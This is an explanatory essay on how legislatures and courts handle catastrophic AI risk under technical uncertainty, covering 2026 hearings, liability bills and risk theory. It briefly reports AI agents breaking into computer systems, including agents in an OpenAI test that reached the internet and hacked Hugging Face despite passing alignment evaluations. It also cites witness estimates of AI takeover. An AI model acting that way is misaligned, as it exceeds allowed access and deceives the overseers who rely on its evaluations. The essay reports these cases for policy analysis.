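# Legislating against catastrophic technological risk under technical uncertainty

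## What a legislature does not know when a technology is new

Legislation against catastrophic technological risk is meant to prevent very large harm from a single event, usually before any such event has happened. Nuclear power prompted laws of this kind in the twentieth century, and artificial intelligence (AI) is prompting them now. California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish their policies for addressing catastrophic risks (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026). The people who draft such laws work under technical uncertainty, meaning that they do not know whether the technology will cause the harm, how it would do so, or whether a proposed safeguard would prevent it.

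The New York City Council faced this uncertainty on 5 October 2026, when all 51 members sat as one committee, for the first time since 2022, to weigh a package of AI bills from the Speaker, Julie Menin. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic a month earlier, testified that humanity would more likely than not lose control of advanced AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not say how big the risk was. According to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), they talked instead about how their systems already improve daily life and how hard they work on safety.

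Nobody at the New York City Council's hearing on AI risks had seen the catastrophe under discussion. However, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had recently broken into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies, as Chen (2026) noted in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. The witnesses disagreed about whether those break-ins were small early versions of the catastrophe or a separate, more ordinary security problem, and a council member would need a view on that before voting.

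### Occurrence, mechanism and remedy

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, Parson writes that controlling a risk requires knowing what the risk is, which activities influence it, and through what causal mechanism. Without that knowledge, nobody can work out which intervention would reduce the harm, or at what cost.

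One unknown is whether the harm will happen at all. In the early 1970s, biologists began to splice genes from one organism into another (recombinant DNA). Some relevant experts saw a real risk that modified organisms would spread catastrophically, and others disputed it. Physicists later had a similar argument over whether new particle colliders could destroy the Earth. The research went ahead in both cases, and no catastrophe followed. Parson does not treat this as proof that the risks were assessed well, because a lucky gamble would have had the same outcome.

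The mechanism is how a technology causes harm, and it can be unknown even when the technology is familiar. Chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals once thought benign, were already in large-scale use when Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. A new technology can also cause harm through a known mechanism. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists know what exhaust does. Parson therefore expects a newly identified mechanism of harm to predict regulatory trouble better than a new technology does.

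When a technology is new, a legislature may not know whether the duty in a bill would prevent the harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, told the council that AI companies were unusually likely to believe they had solved a safety problem when they had only applied a makeshift fix. He cited an internal OpenAI test in which agents reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which are tests of whether a system behaves as its makers intend, and that OpenAI took days to notice. If that account is right, a company could have obeyed a law requiring such evaluations without preventing the break-in.

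A legislature can lack one of these and have another, as with nuclear power, where the remedy worked although the mechanism was only partly understood. Engineers could never identify every way a reactor might fail, but they could build several layers of protection to keep one failure from spreading, and regulators had only a small number of plants to watch. Parson counts the result as a success, with some reservations about waste and weapons material.

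### What a frontier model is

The companies at the New York hearing build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and helping to plan an experiment. Statutes usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

Models acquire those abilities through training, rather than having engineers program them in one by one. Engineers train a very large network of adjustable numbers to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. A procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors, and further training then shapes how the model responds. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) calls the objective deceptively simple, given that a system trained to continue text has overturned an eighty-year-old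 mathematical conjecture. Kokotajlo told the council that such systems are "trained or grown" and not really designed, which makes the field more like psychology than engineering.

Developers can forecast a model's average prediction error well, because it falls along a smooth curve as models get larger. But they cannot tell from the curve which tasks a model of a given size will be able to do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of modular arithmetic, the kind used to add hours on a clock. Smaller models appear unable to do it at all, and then accuracy suddenly starts to climb once training passes about 10^22 operations.

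Chance also affects which abilities a model acquires. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when models of the same size differ only in the random numbers used to start their training, on many tasks some succeed reliably and others fail completely. Greater size only raises the odds of success. The experiments used models with between 14 million and 410 million adjustable numbers, with ten starting points for each size, and traced the sudden jumps in ability to the moment when a model learns a particular pattern for which earlier words to draw on. These models are tiny by frontier standards, so the finding is better evidence that such jumps exist than of how often they occur in the systems legislators care about.

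Forecasting is improving, but no systematic theory can yet predict when a language model will be able to help someone make a biological weapon. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predictions, for individual training runs, of when a model will develop induction heads, internal components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The predictions came with error margins and passed a blind test, but they cover one well-understood component, and a legislator is more likely to ask about biological weapons.

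After a model is released, users find applications and ways of prompting it that its developer never tried, a point that Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Tests before release therefore cover only part of what the model will do.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), and his terms are the ones usually used to explain why the companies could not give the council a number. Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which people cannot form such a group because the situation is nearly unique.

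Insurers can set premiums because they know how often losses occur. If one house in a thousand burns each year and a fire costs £200,000, a premium of £200 covers the losses, even though the insurer does not know which house will burn. Legislators cannot calculate such a rate for a technology with no accident record. Ten years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising whether the annual risk were one in a million or one in fifty.

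Turner's "one in three" is an opinion in the form of a probability, since nobody arrived at it by observing takeovers. Knight thought people normally express their judgement this way. He held that such opinions guide most of what people do, and he saw no practical difference between measured and estimated odds for a single isolated decision. Measured odds are useful when good and bad luck cancel out over many gambles, though Knight noted an exception for a decision on which someone stakes a whole fortune or a life.

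Bayesians reject the distinction between the two, because they hold that a reasonable person can attach a probability to any claim and revise it as evidence comes in. Parson observes that whether someone calls the collider danger "extremely improbable" or "unknowable" mostly reflects how Bayesian that person is.

Carpenter and colleagues think frontier AI is harder than Knight's uncertainty, and a formula from insurance shows why. Total losses up to time t are

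X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the cost of one of them. To use it, an analyst needs a rate at which disasters arrive and a range of costs for each. With a new drug that might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage is and what it does to people, so they mainly need to learn how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, analysts cannot write a full list of the events, and an event nobody has imagined has no Z. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, makes a related complaint about laws that sort AI systems into grades of risk: for some systems neither the probability nor the impact is calculable, so the grade suggests a measurement that nobody has made.

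Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams write AI catastrophe scenarios as detailed as those used in the US terrorism insurance programme, and that underwriters then price them. That programme already has insurers estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over central Atlanta. The scenarios would describe events that nobody had imagined, but insurers would still have no accident record.

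### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Waiting tends to give a legislature more knowledge about a technology, but it also makes the technology harder to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology but do not know what to change to avoid its bad effects, and by the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the motor car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those problems are now well known, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. Companies and workers also acquire a stake in keeping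 things as they are.

Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling recover his remedies, which later writers mostly ignored. They include keeping several technical options open and reducing the dogmatism of experts, and they favor decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone at low cost. (The precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm, is a different response.) Croy makes a good objection, that staying flexible requires some of the foresight Collingridge said was unavailable. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor for it either.

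The historical record is also less bleak than the strict form of the dilemma implies. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and then successfully cut their emissions, though late. Parson argues that such late action succeeds only if the delay doesn't cause sudden collapse or irreversible damage in nature. With a catastrophic risk, nobody knows whether that condition holds.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, quotes the writer Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Even a legislature that understood the technology perfectly on the day of the vote would have this problem a few years later. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging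 Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, describe a case that Congress could have foreseen, in which it tied clean-air requirements to a particular standard for ozone pollution. The same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating the standard, but did not specify what would happen to the requirements when the agency did so. They also report that legislatures, agencies and courts have all become slower in recent decades.

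Winter and Bullock add that institutions are bad at predicting exponential growth even when the figures are public. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew at roughly 25 per cent a year, doubling in size about every three years. With AI, some of the figures are also missing, because a model may have abilities that its creators have not yet noticed.

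### The tools of law

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can command or forbid something directly, or it can give a specialist government agency the power to write detailed regulations. Courts also make law. In common-law countries such as the United States, judges' decisions in individual disputes guide later cases. The most relevant branch here is tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them. They must usually show that the defendant was careless, but under strict liability the defendant pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless.

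According to Marchant and colleagues, legislation and regulation mostly guide conduct before harm occurs, and courts resolve problems afterward. Regulation might require a developer to run tests, file reports or obtain a licence before releasing a model, and a court might order the developer to pay compensation if the model later hurts someone. These roles overlap, because a statute can create liability that applies only after harm, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to be careful beforehand.

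A US Senate subcommittee heard proposals for most of these tools on 30 September 2026 (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Josh Hawley, the chairman, planned a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Another Hawley bill would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI-focused group, wanted compulsory evaluations of models during development and internal use. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already do a good deal, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Ohm was more doubtful about criminal law, because hacking offences can require proof of intent and their drafters had human beings in mind.

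These proposals require different knowledge at different times. Lawmakers who mandate an evaluation need one that detects the danger, so they must know something about the remedy before anything has gone wrong. A court hearing a negligence claim can wait until the harm has occurred, but it must then understand how it happened well enough to determine who caused it and what a careful developer would have done.

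## Why legislators take up disasters that have not happened

Legislators have a reason to act before harm occurs, rather than wait for it as courts do, when the possible loss is very large. The average loss is easy to calculate for asteroids because craters and telescope observations can be used to estimate how often they hit. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, estimates that an object about three kilometres wide, big enough to devastate the whole planet, hits the Earth roughly every ten million years. If such an impact killed all eight billion people alive today, the average toll would be 800 deaths a year, which would justify paying for some telescopes. But in almost every year the toll is zero, so there are no bereaved families to ask legislators for an asteroid law. Nobody can do the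 same calculation for AI, because nobody knows the average interval between AI catastrophes.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether spending on disaster prevention helps politicians win elections. They matched the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with federal spending on natural disasters in the three years before each vote. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. Some counties always get more storms than others, and in some years the president's party does well everywhere, so they compared each county with itself over time and removed whatever all counties had in common in a given year.

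Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Where it rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although it was a much better use of money. Each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $15 is an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably save less. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

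Voters did not reward presidents for spending on disaster preparedness, and not just because the benefits often arrive after the president has left office. They also ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and they ignored large projects as much as small ones. Who received the money mattered more, since voters responded to relief that went directly to individuals but not to relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win votes with a law against catastrophic risk, because such a law gives no money directly to individuals.

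Later research suggests that voters are less indifferent than this. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino that traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages. Personal experience of disasters made less difference than people tend to assume. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found more public interest in preparedness than legislators typically expect. Both findings are compatible with the election results, because a voter can favour levees without knowing, on election day, that anyone has built one.

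People who live by a river learn from its floods because floods recur. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with the familiar tragedy of the commons, in which many people each take too much of a shared resource, such as a fishery. Societies can overcome the tragedy of the commons because they learn from experience to act together. A sufficiently rare catastrophe gives them no such experience, and Wiener attributes the resulting neglect to both psychological shortcuts and political forces. One of these shortcuts is probably the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how probable an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. If there is no example, the event tends to feel impossible, whatever experts think.

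### Attention that outruns the evidence

Judging a risk by how easily an example comes to mind can also produce too much law once people have an example. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 1999) describes how this happens. A striking event frightens some people, who say so in public. Others know little about the risk and reasonably take those statements as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet, because doubting looks callous. Each new statement makes the danger easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely, which prompts more statements. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade and people who set one off on purpose availability entrepreneurs.

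Love Canal is a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old waterway where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. By 1978 the local press was running stories about burnt children and black sludge, although the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had judged the contamination too slight to pose a threat. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door to organise protests and urged neighbours to report every symptom they had. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency. Governor Hugh Carey was in a close race for re-election, and residents were screaming "You're killing our children!" at him. He agreed to move 239 families at public expense. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Follow-up studies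 found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents.

Carey had much more to lose by doing too little than by doing too much. If the move was unnecessary, the state would waste some money, but if he refused and children fell ill, voters would blame him. Kuran and Sunstein see the same pressure after TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Officials apparently did not believe terrorists were responsible, but they feared sounding careless, and the government soon adopted security measures that cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Those measures may even have caused deaths, since they made flying slower and more expensive and gave some travellers a reason to drive, which is far more dangerous.

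Corrections to alarming risk estimates tend to come too late. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. The EPA put the figure at one in 111,000, but by the time it announced this estimate, shops and school lunchrooms had got rid of their apples. The agency later revised the figure to one in 250,000. Some scientists still defend the original warning, and Kuran and Sunstein allow that a reader may disagree with them about any single case and still accept their general account.

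They also concede that such campaigns often do good by "overcoming public torpor", and their own history of Superfund supports a counterargument. EPA officials had been working on a waste-site law before Love Canal became news, and the publicity got it through Congress. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that the US parties now cooperate mostly in crises. After the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, for example, they passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety. Someone who thinks a technology could kill many people might therefore conclude that legislators who wait for calm will never act.

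This account seems right about timing, but it doesn't help a legislator tell a justified scare from a mistaken one. If the catastrophe has never happened, there may be no later study to settle the matter. Two years after Congress passed Superfund, the EPA could report on 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater from Love Canal and comparison areas, but nobody can take such samples for a future AI disaster. Kuran and Sunstein recommend peer review, cost-benefit analysis and better insulation of civil servants from public demands. Those safeguards would have been useful in the scare over Alar-treated apples. For a risk with almost no data, however, reviewers would have little to review, and the insulation would block one of the few pressures that get such a risk onto the agenda.

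### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Concern about rare disasters can also produce a law that restricts nobody. In June 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed that December as part of a much larger act. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022) said such events were unlikely and hard to foresee, but supported the bill because the possible harm was large and the government should be better prepared. The committee mentioned the abuse of AI as one emerging risk. It also determined that the bill would have "no regulatory impact" and would impose no mandates on private companies, and approved it by voice vote.

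The U.S. Code now defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Recent US laws and bills on AI set a far lower bar for catastrophe, usually about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law that defines global catastrophic risk makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for reporting to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. The report must include recommendations for legislation, but the Code describes these as measures to support further evaluation and assessment.

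The first report was due in December 2023 but was published at about the end of October 2024, according to Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*. This RAND study by Willis and colleagues covered AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The analysts estimated that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling about it.

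Willis and colleagues listed a pause in AI development and continued human oversight of AI decisions in high-risk fields among the possible ways to reduce the risk, but their recommendations to governments were milder. They called for more risk assessment, federally funded research and international dialogue, followed by specific plans where an assessment had adequate evidence behind it. They said their own assessment of AI lacked such evidence. It gave members of Congress no strong reason either to restrict AI or to feel reassured about it. The next report is due in 2033, a schedule better suited to volcanic risk, which changes slowly, than to software.

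### Congress in September 2026

Attention to AI rose much faster in 2026. Over the summer, groups of AI agents broke into websites and computer systems, incidents that later came up at the New York hearing. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Legislators find such warnings hard to dismiss because the people giving them have worked with the models and often have something to lose by speaking.

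Members of Congress already had bills ready, as the EPA had before Love Canal. One was Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal's bill for a federal programme to test advanced AI. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch", a way for a person to shut a system down. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had written the FRONTIER Act, which would make large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk and would override state laws on AI development for three years. According to Solender, the insiders' warnings revived these older proposals.

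On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that US senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By the next day they were disagreeing about how far it should go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). The negotiators were considering making companies responsible for designing safe products, with a role for the federal courts (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The version described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) would give developers a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty of care is attractive when nobody is sure which safeguards work, because senators don't have to specify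 one. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Hawley and Blumenthal were the most explicit about why Congress should act. In a letter that Axios published on 15 September, they asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. They wrote that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. They were concerned about damage to the country's computer infrastructure, a much narrower harm than the extinction Coxon feared. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to letting the industry do what it wanted and called for strong federal standards and independent testing.

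Outside groups gave broader reasons. On 16 September, twenty organisations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing both the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. One of the twenty, Americans for Responsible Innovation, published the letter (ARI, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who testified in New York three weeks later, signed it as individuals, as did Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly.

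Several leading Republicans were unmoved. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes President Trump, who called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the fears of extinction were overstated. He said companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law. Senate Majority Whip John Barrasso pointed to the short timetable and other priorities.

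Of these four, only Trump and Johnson disputed the danger. Tillis disagreed about the remedy and Barrasso about the timing, so a more alarming incident would not necessarily have won either of them over. Several senators told Roll Call that AI regulation had not been discussed in any depth at their party's policy lunch on 15 September. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which would last until after the vote.

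On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". The same day, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before, but warned that regulation might take a while. By 29 September, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

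Even so, more proposals followed, many of them from Democrats who expected to win control of Congress. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs previewed a bill that would have a federal agency set standards and give the government an emergency switch to shut models down. Cantwell published a framework for "constant oversight" by government and independent experts, and Trahan published a bill on liability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban artificial superintelligence.

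Party rivalry was part of the reason legislators took up AI disasters that had not happened. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill between the election and the new Congress, and wanted an alternative ready. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The White House also announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. Hashim and Irwin expected none of the bills to pass in 2026.

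## The case for leaving responsibility to the courts

If Congress passes none of its AI bills, people harmed by an AI system can still sue. Some scholars and campaigners think the courts should have the main role whether or not those bills pass. Lawmakers do not know which precautions would prevent a catastrophe, so these advocates want them to decide who pays for harm and let companies figure out how to avoid it. People who accept this argument disagree about whether existing law is good enough or legislatures should make it stricter for AI.

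### The argument against new statutes

Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures should rarely write laws for a particular technology. The argument starts from a historical pattern in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church at first hailed the printing press as a "divine art", but after the Reformation it required approval for new books and drew up an index of forbidden ones. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, the Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a restrictive code because they feared the government would impose one.

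Elevators had a similar history. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York and had an assistant cut the rope, to show that a new safety brake would stop the platform from falling. Customers were still so wary that the first department store to install a passenger elevator had to take it out. Courts handled accidents under the ordinary law of negligence, which requires reasonable care, but legislatures also passed a mass of detailed statutes. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that went faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

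Although those rules look silly now, other elevator statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. Elevators became safe under both statutes and negligence law, so their history cannot show that negligence suits alone would have been enough.

Dickinson thinks legislators cannot know enough to write good rules, which makes their fear more damaging. He attributes this to what economists call the knowledge problem. Friedrich Hayek, who first described it in 1937, held that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in scattered, often contradictory pieces held by individuals. To regulate self-driving cars well, a legislature would have to understand sensors and software, which is hard but possible. It would also have to know about local roads and weather, and how much risk each person would accept for convenience. People often don't know how much risk they would accept until they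 have to choose. Lawmakers may not be able to settle even the purely scientific questions. Researchers have studied alcohol for about a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people.

The knowledge problem matters most for rules about everyday use, such as how an app may present choices to its customers. It matters less for a rule meant to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, because hardly anyone's legitimate plans depend on that help. Dickinson also expects people to find good answers through trial and error, but they can do this only if they survive their errors.

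Legislators who lack knowledge usually get it from the companies they want to regulate. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the bodies that oversee it. Each company has a lot at stake in the details of a law and each voter has very little, so the companies put more effort into shaping them. In 2018, for example, California's legislators rushed to pass a privacy act to avoid a stricter ballot measure, and relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Large companies could also absorb the costs of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals. Capture weakened the act, but Dickinson concedes that it still gave people meaningful new rights.

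A badly drafted law can last for decades because repeal is difficult. Agencies also face so many compulsory analyses and legal challenges that they avoid updating their own rules, a problem known as ossification. Dickinson's main example of an outdated law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to deal with hackers, making it an offence to exceed one's authorised access to certain government computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically every computer on the internet. Once most people used a computer at work, a prosecutor could argue that an employee who checked personal email against company policy had broken federal law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons. The example shows the risk of relying on statutes, but it also reflects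 badly on the courts, because lower courts had disagreed about the question for many years.

### What general law can already do

Dickinson would rather rely on standards than on rules. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves a judge or jury to decide what the circumstances required. Judges can apply a standard to facts that nobody foresaw when it became law. If a chatbot falsely reports that a mayor went to prison for bribery, defamation law already covers the statement. The company may be liable because it designed the system badly, or because it learned that the statement was false and kept publishing it.

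Courts can also handle accidents that nobody can fully explain. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle and hits another vehicle. The injured driver may never find the flaw in the software. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can presume carelessness if such accidents don't normally happen without it, and the company must then show that it was careful. English judges used this reasoning in 1863, after a barrel fell from a flour dealer's window onto a pedestrian. More recently, an American court allowed claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars to go ahead, although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug.

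This general law also includes contract, fraud and criminal law. Criminal law may be the weakest part where AI agents act on their own, because hacking offences can require proof of intent, as Paul Ohm told senators.

Dickinson arrives at what the policy analyst Adam Thierer calls permissionless innovation. By default, people may build and release new technology without prior approval. The law intervenes when the technology demonstrably causes harm, and innovators remain liable for injuries. Thierer argues that precaution not only reduces efficiency but also prevents people from learning what a forbidden experiment would have led to.

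Waiting for proof of harm made sense with elevators because their accidents killed a few people at a time, and engineers and judges could learn from each one. Printing presses and comic books were not going to kill thousands of people at once either, so the scares about them are weak evidence about technologies that might.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, address the problem more directly. They argue that the slowness of courts can be a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake, and that lawsuits bring out facts about failures that nobody could have predicted before a product's release. But they accept that "truly novel, systemic risks" may justify narrow, temporary statutes on top of the common law. Such a statute would have a sunrise clause, which delays enforcement until the government has the expertise to enforce the law properly, and a sunset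 clause, which ends the law unless legislators renew it. It would also require a later review of whether the law had reduced the harm.

This is a large concession, because an AI catastrophe would be about as novel and systemic as a risk can be. It leaves a presumption against legislating, which a serious enough danger could overcome.

### A strict liability statute for frontier AI

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls proving carelessness an "impossible burden" for victims, who cannot see how a developer designed and trained a model or what it decided about safety. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, therefore published a model bill in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The bill would apply strict liability to frontier AI, as the law already does to activities that are dangerous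 even when done carefully, such as blasting and storing explosives.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would apply this rule only to catastrophes. The threshold is 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries need not come from one event, so the rule would apply if a developer's models caused ten deaths a month for ten months. The Act sets no number for disruption of infrastructure, so a court would have to decide how much is significant.

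The bill would hold only frontier developers liable. These are companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, a threshold each state could change, and that control a model capable of causing a catastrophe. If two such companies had worked on the same model, victims could claim the full amount from either, and the companies could then dispute their shares. Businesses that only use, host or resell a model would be exempt, as would universities, but other laws would still apply to both.

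Under the model bill, a developer could not escape liability by showing that its model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. This matters because developers often do not know what a model will do, and under negligence law a company might argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen a newly acquired ability.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can run or modify the model. The bill would make these developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including any that a modified version caused. This looks more lenient than the general rule, which has no foreseeability test or five-year limit, but it could be harsher in practice because a developer cannot recall published weights or monitor how people use them. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model",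 which the bill never defines. The term presumably means a frontier model, but the drafters should define it so that defendants cannot exploit the ambiguity.

Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury. The state's attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the catastrophe disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers could not use contracts to force victims into arbitration or to pass the damages on to business customers. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

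Dickinson describes strict liability for physical injuries from AI as "a viable path", and disagrees with the Future of Life Institute mostly about who should adopt it. Dickinson would let judges extend existing doctrine case by case. The institute wants a legislature to establish the liability in advance, so that companies know about it while they can still make their models safer. The institute has the better argument here, because a rule that judges announce only after the first catastrophe cannot have encouraged anyone to prevent it.

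### How liability is supposed to make companies careful

The economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the theory behind both proposals. His *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives an example in which an accident would cost its victims 100. With no precautions, it has a 15 per cent chance of happening. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the chance to 10 per cent, and high care costs 6 and reduces it to 8 per cent. Adding the cost of care to the average loss gives 15 for no care, 13 for moderate care and 14 for high care. Moderate care is therefore best for society, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

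Under strict liability, the company pays for both the precautions and the accidents, so it will choose moderate care out of self-interest. The court has to measure the victims' loss, but neither it nor the legislature has to know what care costs or how much it reduces the risk. In a negligence case, the court also has to determine how much care was reasonable, which makes strict liability attractive under technical uncertainty.

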